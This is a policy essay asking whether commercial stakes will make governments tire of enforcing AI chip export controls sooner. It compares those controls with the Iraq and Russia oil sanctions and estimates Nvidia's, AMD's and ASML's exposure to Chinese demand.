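# Would AI's Commercial and Strategic Value Make Governments Tire of Enforcing Controls Sooner?

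## What is enforcement fatigue, and what would have to be enforced on AI?

Enforcement fatigue is a decline in enforcing states' willingness to bear the burden of a restriction they still formally support. Sanctions researchers have observed it mostly in embargoes on oil, arms and general trade. It now matters for artificial intelligence because the best-known AI restriction is also a trade restriction. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of the specialised chips used to train and run the most capable AI systems. Most proposals for AI treaties depend on controlling the same chips. How long any such controls could last depends partly on how soon the governments enforcing them tire.

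Brookings' *Economic Sanctions*, a policy brief from the late 1990s, gives the standard account of the causes of enforcement fatigue. The issue that prompted the sanctions loses its emotional force, and the suffering of the target's population weakens resolve. The target also adjusts by finding workarounds and making its own substitutes. Lysons (2007), in *Maintenance of Sanctions Regimes*, adds rising implementation costs and the lack of an end date.

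Yet sanctions are also hard to lift. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* points to the political risk for a leader who seems to capitulate, and to the difficulty of getting several governments to stop at the same time. A government that no longer wants to bear the burden of a restriction but does not want the blame for ending it can leave the law in place and stop chasing violators.

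The United Nations embargo on Iraq followed this course. The Security Council cut off almost all trade in August 1990 to force Iraq out of Kuwait, an aim that nearly every government shared. Iraq had left by March 1991, but the Council kept the embargo for wider and vaguer aims. Turkey openly allowed an illegal trade in Iraqi oil from that year, and according to the Washington Institute, the United States often implicitly approved. By 1998 the French foreign minister was calling the sanctions "cruel, ineffective and dangerous", and in December 1999 the Council removed the ceiling on the oil that Iraq could sell under UN supervision. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that France and Russia were the first countries to test the limits on flights to Baghdad, in 2000. That October, Jordan stopped monitoring Iraq-bound cargo at its port of Aqaba. Britain and the United States proposed a narrower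 set of controls in 2001. In *'Re-energizing' UN Sanctions on Iraq*, Eisenstadt (2001) predicted that these "smart sanctions" would give way to "smart sanctions fatigue". The Council lifted the non-military sanctions only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

Iraq is an imperfect guide to AI. Much of the opposition to the sanctions there was a response to the misery of ordinary Iraqis, and a ban on selling advanced chips causes nothing comparable. But in both cases, the target adapts and the enforcers incur losses.

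### What does not count as fatigue

Evasion is when a firm or the target gets around a restriction that the state still means to enforce. Smuggling through Lebanon began as evasion, because militias held some ports that the central government could not reach. Defection is when a participating state relaxes, ignores or knowingly fails to police a restriction it had agreed to uphold. Lysons cites reports that Turkey regulated and taxed the illicit oil, which counts as defection, and a European diplomat told RFE/RL that the Security Council itself tended to ignore oil smuggled to Jordan and Turkey. A government's response once it knows about the trade usually shows which of the two it is, but governments can be divided. The American firm Bayoil reportedly had tacit approval from the State Department for its Iraqi dealings and later faced charges for them.

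A restriction can also fail before anyone has had time to tire of enforcing it. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in the 1930s, the League of Nations considered cutting off Italy's oil but dropped the idea. Al Majalla's *Eat grass* recounts that the League had no way to stop the United States, a major producer that was not a member, from selling. A chip control that left out a major supplier would have the same design defect from its first day.

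Governments also relax restrictions for reasons other than fatigue. According to Harrell's *Has the US Reached "Peak Sanctions"?* (2024), American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by more than a million barrels a day, and the Obama administration then traded relief for sharp limits on Iran's nuclear programme, which the sanctions were meant to secure. A relaxation looks more like fatigue when the enforcing state gets nothing in return that bears on the restriction's original purpose. Some cases fall in between. In December 2025, for example, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

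### Why the controls fall on chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers through a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and running the finished model takes more of the same. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do many of these calculations at once, which makes them far faster at this work than ordinary processors. The processing power they supply is called compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as its forerunner GPT-2 required.

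Compute is also the ingredient that governments can most easily count. Algorithms and data can cross a border as files, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised machines that very few firms can make. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the chips at the centre of the dispute with China. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips require. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude from this concentration that governments could track every new AI chip and, in the worst case, halt production. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers,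 while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

AI chip production is concentrated, but the chips disperse once they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified the actual facilities for only 15% of them, in a search confined to large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. The number of chips needed for a given capability may also fall as algorithms improve. More actors could then break a rule that restricts a fixed level of capability, and enforcing it would cost more each year. Oil controls don't really face this problem, because a barrel of oil does much the same work from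 year to year.

The American controls of October 2022 covered both the chips and the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, set out the terms in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also reached some products made outside the United States. On the manufacturing side, BIS required licences for items going to Chinese plants that made any of the following:

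- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers denote more advanced processes);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned plants and would judge plants owned by multinationals case by case. American citizens and firms also needed a licence to support production at such plants. The measures took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October.

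Two features of these rules bear on fatigue. The announcement named no condition that China could meet to end them, so they were open-ended from the start, whereas the Iraq embargo became open-ended only after Kuwait was free. The rules also depended on other governments. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called equipment controls the most decisive American leverage because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied machines. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) records that Washington had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls into line. Either country could in principle tire of enforcing them on its own schedule.

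### Small groups with large stakes

Concentrated production makes a control easier to police, but it also creates a few firms that would gain a great deal from ending it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why this matters politically, first at length in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) and later in brief in *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an encyclopedia entry reissued after his death. His argument starts with shared benefits. If lobbying changes a law, everyone the new law helps will benefit, including those who contributed nothing. In a large group, one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome, so each member does better by leaving the work to others.

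If a policy is worth *V* to a group of *n* equal members and a campaign to secure it costs *C*, a single member will pay for the whole campaign only if its share of the gain exceeds the cost (*V/n* > *C*). Suppose the policy is worth $1 billion and the campaign costs $10 million. If two firms split the gain equally, each would get $500 million, and either would be willing to pay for the campaign alone. If 100 million citizens split it, each would get $10, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon writing letters. According to lecture notes from UC San Diego, small groups also cost less to organise, and a group with uneven stakes may act because one member gains enough to bear the cost itself. Large groups can still organise, but they must first create a reward or penalty that applies only to individual members.

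Olson's reasoning suggests that chip sellers will fight a control harder than the public will defend it, even if the public has more at stake in total. But the small, intense group could be on either side of a dispute. The Brookings brief uses the same observation about small organised groups to explain why Congress imposed so many sanctions. Security hawks, or domestic rivals of the firms that want to sell, could be the organised minority that keeps a control in place.

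The logic also applies to governments. A handful of states that hold the chokepoints should find it easier to act together than all the members of the United Nations did over Iraq. The drawback is that the largest member tends to carry more than its share of the burden, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small", and so would save the most by giving up.

### Denying a rival and restraining oneself

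The October 2022 controls are part of a denial regime, in which one group of states withholds a technology from a rival. Most proposed AI treaties are mutual-restraint agreements, in which rivals limit their own AI development and enforce the limits on each other and on outsiders. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would cap the compute used in training, locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the two approaches as alternatives: if strong export controls and tight security preserved an American lead, Washington could regulate frontier AI at home and might not need a treaty, at least for a while.

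The enforcement mechanisms differ accordingly. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey, seven provide for on-site inspectors and seven for a registry of chip locations, while only three include export controls on AI chips. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is a hybrid, under which a state could import advanced chips only if it had accepted international safeguards on AI.

Evidence about fatigue in a denial regime therefore applies only partly to mutual restraint. The firms, the chokepoints and the sellers' wish to sell would be largely the same, but the enforcers would give up something quite different. A state that denies chips to a rival gives up sales and keeps building its own AI. Under mutual restraint it gives up some of that AI, which may be worth far more to it than the sales. China never agreed to the American controls, so it breaks no promise by evading them,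 whereas a treaty partner that cheats gives everyone else a reason to stop complying. Nobody has yet run a mutual-restraint agreement on frontier AI. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only its technical feasibility, not the commercial and political friction that would cause fatigue.

Oil embargoes and chip controls also tempt different parties to break them. An oil embargo forbids buying from the target, which responds with discounts that tempt importing countries. Iraq sold to its neighbours below the market price and, as Eisenstadt noted, cultivated influence with their governments by doing so. A chip control forbids selling to the target, which responds by offering a premium that tempts producers and middlemen. Oil is also burnt soon after it is sold, so an enforcer who relents for a month can tighten again with little lasting harm, whereas chips sold in that month keep computing for years.

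### How to tell whether fatigue is faster

The time from a restriction's start to its first formal relaxation is the easiest measure to take, but it is easy to misread. The Security Council first authorised limited Iraqi oil sales in August 1991, a year after the embargo began, but Iraq resisted the terms and sales started only in 1996. For chips, the database Global Trade Alert dates an easing of American licence policy to 14 January 2026, thirty-nine months after the first controls, though BIS had licensed particular sales some months earlier. By these dates, the oil embargo softened sooner. However, the 1991 resolution was a humanitarian measure that kept the proceeds in a UN account, and Turkey's illegal trade with Iraq was already under way. Britain or the United States could also veto an end to the Iraq sanctions, so weakening commitment led to leakage, whereas BIS can loosen its own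 rules by regulation, so weakening commitment can lead it to license more sales.

The share of restricted trade that gets through is a better guide to what is happening in practice. It is hard to estimate because smuggling is hidden, and it mixes evasion with defection. Lawful redesign complicates it further, since Nvidia and AMD have sold China chips that they tuned to fall just below the American thresholds. Penalties help to separate the causes. If leakage grows while prosecutions and fines keep pace, the smugglers are probably getting better, but if penalties dwindle as leakage grows, the enforcer is probably losing interest. American law called for sanctions on countries that violated the UN embargo on Iraq, yet Jordan kept receiving American aid and Washington waived the penalties for Turkey. When there is little leakage, few penalties may only mean that firms are obeying.

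It is also informative to see which state relaxes first. Over Iraq, neighbours that had lost much of their trade gave way early, and the two sponsors of the sanctions held out longest in public. With chips, the United States loosened rules it had written itself. A coalition can also weaken before any member breaks a rule. Peez finds a steep decline in American and European cooperation on sanctions generally in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*.

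Five pressures could move these measures for AI. The first and most obvious is the money that enforcers forgo. This should be counted against the best alternative use of the same chips, because a seller with other eager customers loses less than its forgone Chinese sales suggest. The second is who bears that loss, which matters separately for the reason Olson gave. The third is belief that the control works, because few governments will accept losses for long to withhold something that the target gets anyway. The fourth is growth in the stakes, which could push either way because more capable AI makes both the forbidden sale and the successful denial worth more. The fifth, fear of the target, is the most likely to keep enforcers committed, provided that they share it and that it lasts longer than the alarm over Kuwait did.

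## Who gained when states defected from oil sanctions, and who paid for compliance?

Sanctions on Iraqi and Russian oil show who profited from violations and who paid for compliance. The Iraqi accounts are unusually complete because investigators obtained records from Iraqi ministries after the regime fell. The Russian accounts are less complete, but in 2026 a sudden oil shortage raised fuel prices in the enforcing states and directly tested their commitment.

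### Iraq's surcharges, kickbacks and smuggled oil

From December 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme allowed Iraq to sell crude at a price the UN considered fair. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, which could fund only humanitarian goods and other approved purposes. But Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, and used that freedom to raise money outside the account.

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the Independent Inquiry Committee that investigated these payments. Its 2005 report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime*, linked illegal surcharges to the contracts of 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil, and kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that supplied goods. Iraq took $229 million in surcharges and about $1.55 billion in kickbacks, a total of about $1.8 billion. The Committee cautioned that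 a listed company had not necessarily made a payment or known of one, because an agent or a later buyer might have been responsible.

Buyers could afford a surcharge only if the official price was below what refiners would pay. Iraq often allocated oil to people it considered influential, such as campaigners against the sanctions. The beneficiary sold the oil through a little-known intermediary, a trading house paid the intermediary a premium over the official price, and some of the premium could go back to Iraq as the surcharge. Between autumn 2000 and autumn 2002, Iraq usually asked for 10 to 30 cents a barrel, or $100,000 to $300,000 on a cargo of a million barrels. From mid-2000, Iraq also demanded kickbacks on the goods it bought, generally 10% of a contract's value, and suppliers often inflated their prices to recover the money from the UN account. Suppliers who did this lost nothing,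 and Iraqi civilians bore the cost because the account bought less for them.

A few firms handled a large part of this business. At the end of 2000, Iraq tried to raise the surcharge to 50 cents, UN officials warned traders that such payments were illegal, and many regular customers stopped buying. Four traders (Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol) then took a much larger role, buying mainly through intermediaries. The Independent Inquiry Committee examined in detail 23 companies or groups that sold goods to Iraq. They accounted for 23% of Iraq's purchases and about a third of the kickbacks, although the Committee had picked some of them for their size.

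The French bank BNP had divided loyalties because it held the UN programme's account and also issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit that financed oil purchases. This let it see which large firms were behind shell companies, but it owed those firms confidentiality. The Committee found no evidence that BNP knew of the surcharges customers paid through its accounts, but it did find that BNP was in the best position to ask and did not.

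The Security Council's sanctions committee eventually curbed Iraq's oil surcharges without having to catch violators. Some members began withholding approval of the official price until after tankers had loaded, so buyers no longer knew whether a premium would be worth paying. Demand fell, and Iraq dropped the surcharge by autumn 2002.

The inquiry estimated that Iraq earned $10.99 billion from oil smuggled outside the programme, about six times its income from surcharges and kickbacks, according to a summary on ReliefWeb. CFR, an American think tank, cites similar figures from a 2004 CIA investigation, with $10.9 billion from smuggling and $1.7 billion from payments within the programme. Thousands of vehicles carried goods across Iraq's borders in both directions, and neither the UN nor its member states inspected much of the traffic. The inquiry's earlier volume, *The Management of the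 United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), blamed differences among member states for the toleration of large-scale smuggling. Governments largely knew about the smuggling, and much of it was defection by states, whereas most of the surcharges were evasion by firms.

These sums are what Iraq received, not what its partners made. A neighbouring country gained the difference between Iraq's price and the world price, plus what its hauliers and refiners earned and its government collected in tax from handling the oil. Those gains reached many more people than the traders' margins did, but only in the few countries that bordered Iraq.

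Oil companies with contracts to develop Iraqi fields needed the sanctions to end. Lukoil of Russia and China National Petroleum Corporation signed such contracts in 1997 but could not produce oil while the sanctions lasted. Companies in this position earn nothing from smuggling, so they have reason to lobby for repeal. Smugglers have reason to lobby for lax enforcement instead, because they profit from a discount that disappears once trade is legal.

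The evidence that these gains changed any government's mind is weaker. Russian companies received almost a third of the oil sold under the programme, and French companies received the next largest share. Both governments pressed for looser sanctions, but Iraq chose its customers partly because their governments were already friendly. Iraq's approach to Washington is more informative. Its vice-president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, told the inquiry that Baghdad had at first allocated oil to American companies to soften US policy. When the policy did not change, Iraq gave the oil to Russian companies. The sums were small for an economy the size of America's, so the episode only shows that modest commercial favours did not persuade a committed enforcer to relax sanctions.

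### Who captured the Russian discount?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, Britain and the United States stopped buying most Russian oil. They also adopted a price cap, under which Western shipping and insurance firms may handle Russian crude for other buyers only if it sells at or below a set price. Berliner Zeitung's *102 Milliarden Dollar* puts the American cap at $60 a barrel and the EU's, since February 2026, at $44.10. India and China agreed to neither measure, so they are not defecting when they buy Russian oil, but their refiners' profits show what enforcing states give up by not buying it.

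Russia sold its oil to new buyers at a lower price. The research group CREA (2026) calculated that Russia's crude exports in the fourth year of the war were 6% above their pre-invasion volume, although revenue from them had fallen by 18% in a year.

Estimates of buyers' savings vary widely, mostly because analysts measure the discount at different points on the voyage. In early November 2026, sellers offered Urals, Russia's main export blend, at $31 a barrel below the Brent benchmark in Baltic ports and $33 below at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea. But crude for December delivery to India's west coast cost only $2.25 less than Brent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026).

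India imported about 1.65 million barrels of Russian crude a day that month, according to data in Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing*. Over 30 days, a discount of $31 a barrel would have saved its refiners about $1.5 billion, and a discount of $2.25 about $110 million. The choice of benchmark can even turn the saving into a loss. UA.News' *India has cut back on Russian oil purchases* (2026) reported that Russian crude was selling in India at a premium to Dubai, the usual Middle Eastern benchmark, while Iraqi and Saudi crude sold at a discount to it. An Indian refiner that could buy Gulf oil may therefore have saved nothing by buying Russian crude.

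Indian refiners received only about a sixth of the discount on Russian crude. By 27 November, the crude averaged $66.20 a barrel at Russia's western ports, about $32 less than Brent, but cost $93.07 delivered to India's west coast, $5.60 less than Brent. The remaining $27 of the discount covered freight and other delivery costs, including any middlemen's profits. Some of it may have gone back to Russia, but UNIAN's *Російською нафтою торгують з найбільшими знижками з липня*, citing Bloomberg, says the amount is unclear. Counting the whole port discount as the refiners' gain would overstate it several times over.

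India's purchases of Russian oil also had a benefit that the discount doesn't measure. If India had refused the oil and Russia had found no other customer, Indian refiners would have competed for other supplies and driven up the world price. Avoiding that increase helped fuel users everywhere, including in countries that enforced the embargo. The refiners' private gain is only what they saved relative to competitors who bought elsewhere.

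A handful of companies received a sizeable part of that private gain. Reliance Industries alone imported around 364,000 barrels of Russian crude a day in September 2026, nearly a fifth of India's total, and then bought more while the country as a whole bought less. Refiners could also profit by turning Russian crude into fuel for Europe, which was enforcing the sanctions. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, told RFE/RL that this had been a big part of the business model for Indian refineries in particular. In January 2026, the EU banned products made from Russian crude. China has gone further in defending its refiners. In May 2026, it issued an order barring enforcement of US sanctions on five of them, according to *Russia's oil windfall outlasts the US's wartime waiver* (Gnana and Fitzgerald, 2026).

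### Why an embargo can raise everyone's fuel bill

When oil becomes expensive, people cannot quickly replace their cars, lorries or boilers, so they use only slightly less oil. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. If an embargo removes a share *s* of world supply, the price rises by roughly *s* / (*d* + *q*), where *d* is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign and *q* is the elasticity of supply from other producers. When both elasticities are small, a minor shortage raises the price a lot.

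Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day at $80 each, and the target exports 4 million of them. An embargo stops half of those exports, or 2% of world supply. If other producers cannot increase output and demand has an elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by about 20%, to $96. The target's daily revenue falls from $320 million to $192 million, a loss of $128 million. Buyers pay $16 more for each of the remaining 98 million barrels, or nearly $1.6 billion a day. They therefore pay about $12 extra for every dollar the target loses, and most of that money goes to other oil producers.

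With an elasticity of 0.4, the price would rise by only $4, and buyers would pay less than three dollars for each dollar of damage. Demand becomes more flexible over time as people replace equipment and change their habits, and other producers drill more wells. Consumers' losses should therefore be largest at first and then shrink, the opposite of what we would expect if growing losses caused fatigue.

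Enforcers can spare their own consumers the price rise by letting the target's oil reach countries outside the coalition. World supply then stays about the same, and the embargo hurts the target only by lowering the price it receives. The price cap on Russia follows this logic. But some of the revenue the target loses goes to refiners and middlemen elsewhere, who then have reason to keep the trade going.

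### The waivers of 2026

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Within two weeks, benchmark oil prices passed $100 a barrel. That rise was far smaller than the simple formula would predict from losing a fifth of supply, but the formula is unreliable for shocks that large, and governments and traders could draw on stored oil.

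The US Treasury responded by licensing purchases of Russian oil that its sanctions would otherwise have blocked. Notices from the Treasury's sanctions office confirm the March (OFAC's *Issuance of Russia-related General License* (2026)) and April (OFAC) issue dates. The terms of the India-only licence come from the Indian news site Onmanorama. Those of the May licence come from gCaptain's *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver Through June as Oil Markets Tighten* (2026), and those of the October licence from Financial Express' *Gift to Putin or a route to peace?*.

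| Issued in 2026 | What the licence covered | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Russian oil stranded at sea, for India only | After 30 days |
| 12 March | Russian oil and products loaded by 12 March, for other countries too | 11 April |
| 17 April | Russian oil and products loaded by 17 April | 16 May |
| 18 May | The same cargoes as the April licence, with more time to deliver them | 17 June |
| 9 October | Russian diesel, including cargoes not yet loaded | 7 April 2027 |

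In March, the White House worried that expensive fuel would hurt businesses and consumers before the November midterm elections, Onmanorama reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the March licence "narrowly tailored" and "short-term". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was no time to relax sanctions on Russia, and a British minister said the UK would not loosen its own. On 20 March, the Treasury also issued a waiver for oil from Iran, which the United States was fighting.

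Importing governments played a larger part in April. Bessent said Washington would not renew the Russian waiver, then renewed it two days later. He told senators that more than ten of the poorest and most energy-vulnerable countries had asked him for an extension, according to gCaptain's *US Allows Russia Oil Sales Waiver To Expire Despite Tight Market* (2026). India and Indonesia also lobbied for one. Khaleej Times' *US renews Russian oil waiver amid pressure from countries* (2026) reported that oil fell 9% on the day of the renewal, to about $90 a barrel, because Iran had temporarily reopened the strait. The timing suggests that the importers' requests mattered more than that day's price.

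Bessent defended the waivers in June by arguing that Russia gained very little from them, because its oil "was always going to China", whereas the waivers let American allies have it (Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*). But this argument weakens the case for the waivers. If China would have bought the oil anyway, they added little to world supply and can't have lowered the world price much, so the main beneficiaries would have been the importers who got the cargoes. The more of the oil that was stuck at sea, the more its release helped both consumers and Russia.

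The last of the spring waivers expired on 17 June. President Trump had said the day before that he could soon restore the sanctions because oil was flowing through Hormuz again, according to The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026). Up to that point, Washington had generally relaxed the sanctions when oil supply was tight and restored them when it recovered. A government tired from a long sanctions campaign would have been less likely to restore them.

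Indian refiners' imports of Russian oil peaked at about 2.8 million barrels a day in July, the month after the waiver ended, and fell by about 40% by November as Gulf supplies returned. Some of July's cargoes had probably sailed before the waiver expired, and American sanctions did not cover every Russian seller. Even so, price and availability seem to have influenced the refiners more than Washington's licences did.

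The next relaxation, in October, went further. On 18 September, Trump had signed the Graham Act, which provided for tariffs of up to 100% on the largest buyers of Russian energy. Three weeks later, with American diesel at $6.23 a gallon (Fortune, *Trump signed sweeping Russia sanctions last month*, 2026), he announced a deal with Vladimir Putin for Russian diesel, and the Treasury licensed sales worldwide for six months. On 16 October, he waived the new tariffs and sanctions two days before they were due to take effect (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia*, 2026).

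Anderson (2026), in *Dissecting Trump's Deal for Russian Diesel*, called the announcement a transparent attempt to address fuel prices before the midterms. Critics came from both parties, though one of them, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, said he understood the wish for cheaper diesel (Mint's *Trump-Putin diesel deal* (2026)). The administration may have gained more from the announcement than drivers did from the fuel. Financial Express put the first instalment at about 2.25 million barrels, less than the roughly 2.94 million barrels of diesel that American transport alone uses in a day.

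Another explanation for the October deal is that American envoys saw it as a way to draw Russia back to peace talks, as people familiar with a meeting in Miami told Reuters. If the deal had secured a ceasefire, it would look more like the bargain over Iran's nuclear programme than sanctions fatigue. But Miyares objected in *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn* that Moscow had obtained the relief without making any concession to Ukraine.

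Russia earned $102 billion from crude exports from January to September, compared with $101 billion in all of 2025, according to a European Commission document described by Berliner Zeitung. The Commission attributed most of the increase to the energy crisis, and higher world prices would have raised Russia's income even without any waiver.

In response to the price shock, the United States suspended existing sanctions, while the EU only moderated new ones, even though Europeans buy fuel on the same world market. KSE's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026), from a Ukrainian research institute, found that the Iran war had left less room for tougher measures and that the EU had added exemptions to its 21st sanctions package to get it adopted. Europe's greater exposure to Russia may explain the difference between the two responses, and so may the American electoral calendar.

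### Concentrated gains or diffuse pain?

Concentrated gains explain most of the defection in Iraq's case. A few bordering states would have lost cheap oil and trade by complying, and the smuggling they allowed brought Baghdad far more money than the traders and suppliers did. Fuel prices in the enforcing states probably mattered less after 1996, because the UN programme put Iraqi oil on the market.

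The American waivers of 2026 were mainly a response to costs spread across many drivers. Olson expected such large groups to struggle to organise, but drivers did not need to, because everyone could see the price of diesel and an election was near. Their interests also prevailed over those of an organised domestic industry, since American oil producers had nothing to gain from letting in more Russian supply. Concentrated interests may have had more influence on the April renewal. The Indian government's lobbying served refiners that wanted the crude as well as the consumers it had to protect.

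A chip embargo does not raise the price of anything voters buy every week, so the governments enforcing one should be largely free of the pressure that moved Washington in 2026. Defection is therefore more likely to come from the companies that want to sell the chips, above all Nvidia.

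## Who gains from selling AI chips to a restricted buyer, and how much?

Nvidia has more to gain from selling AI chips to China than any other chip designer, but by late 2026 its licensed sales there made up only about 2% of its revenue. The comparable share was about 15% in early 2025, before Washington restricted the H20. The cost to Nvidia of obeying the controls, which neither percentage measures, is far lower than the size of the Chinese market suggests, because while chips are scarce the company can sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell to China.

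### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's H20 sales around the start of the 2025 restrictions give a good idea of how much the trade was worth. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Without the restrictions, H20s would have made up about 15% of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter, also about 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have had.

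Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It had earlier expected the restriction to cost $5.5 billion (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*).

The US government agreed in July 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but large orders did not follow. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. Fortune (2025) reported that he had already removed China from the company's forecasts and had told CNN that a trade deal would be "a great bonus". Sales recovered a little in 2026, after BIS began to consider licences for the H200.

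The table shows the trade through these changes. The October 2025 figure comes from VectorShift's summary of an earnings call, and the full-year figure comes from The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The July 2026 share comes from Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), and the October 2026 figures come from CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

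| Period ending | What the figure counts | Sales | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (quarter) | H20s sold before the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | 10% |
| October 2025 (quarter) | H20s | About $50 million | Under 0.1% |
| January 2026 (full year) | All sales to customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| July 2026 (quarter) | Licensed H200s | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% of data-centre revenue |
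| October 2026 (quarter) | All licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion | 2% |

The full-year figure is much larger than the others because it covers every Nvidia product. H20s sold before the licence requirement account for less than a quarter of it. The rest could include gaming hardware and chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad.

The percentages also fell because Nvidia grew quickly. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44.1 billion in April 2025 to $115.8 billion in October 2026. If it had sold the same $7.1 billion of chips to China in the later quarter, they would have made up only 6% of the total.

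Nvidia's published figures miss some chips that Chinese companies use through other countries. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion of sales to Singapore, 22% of its revenue, but said customers almost always took delivery elsewhere. In the next quarter it began classifying sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*. A sale to an American server maker now counts as American even if the servers end up with Chinese users.

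Estimates of this indirect exposure differ a lot. Cingari's *Huang Is Out of the Game* reports that Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the previous fiscal year, much of it through South-East Asian intermediaries. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. The German market report *Nvidia vor den Zahlen* says an analyst at the bank UBS thought that export controls endangered up to 10% of revenue. Nvidia's dependence on Chinese demand is therefore probably well above the 2% that it sold under licence, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

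### AMD and ASML

AMD has a smaller AI chip business than Nvidia but faces similar restrictions. The April 2025 restrictions stopped both AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20, and in January 2026 BIS opened the same case-by-case review to AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200. AMD can therefore benefit from any relaxation Nvidia wins without doing much of the lobbying, as Olson's account of groups with uneven stakes predicts.

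The Dutch equipment maker ASML depends more heavily on China. It told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from there, Eastland reports. The income from servicing machines in Chinese factories would be hard to replace, because ASML can't move those machines to another customer. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would originally have banned such servicing, but its sponsors softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. ASML might be able to sell new machines to other chipmakers instead, but China is allowed to buy only its older models, and demand for those may be weaker elsewhere.

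The equipment controls depend on the Dutch government. A Dutch company could lose a much larger share of its income from them than Nvidia would from the chip controls, and the Dutch economy is much smaller than the American one. On commercial grounds alone, the Netherlands has more reason than the United States to tire of enforcing them.

### What a forgone sale costs

A company that doesn't sell to a restricted buyer can put the same chips to their next best use, so the profit it gives up, its opportunity cost, can be far smaller than the forbidden market.

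Suppose a control stops Nvidia from selling 100,000 chips to Chinese customers at $30,000 each, and each chip costs $9,000 to make. If nobody else wants the chips, Nvidia won't make them, and it loses $21,000 of profit on each, or $2.1 billion in total. If other customers would buy all 100,000 at $30,000, and the Chinese customers had offered 5% more, Nvidia loses only the extra $1,500 on each chip, or $150 million. The same ban therefore costs Nvidia 93% less when other customers would buy the chips.

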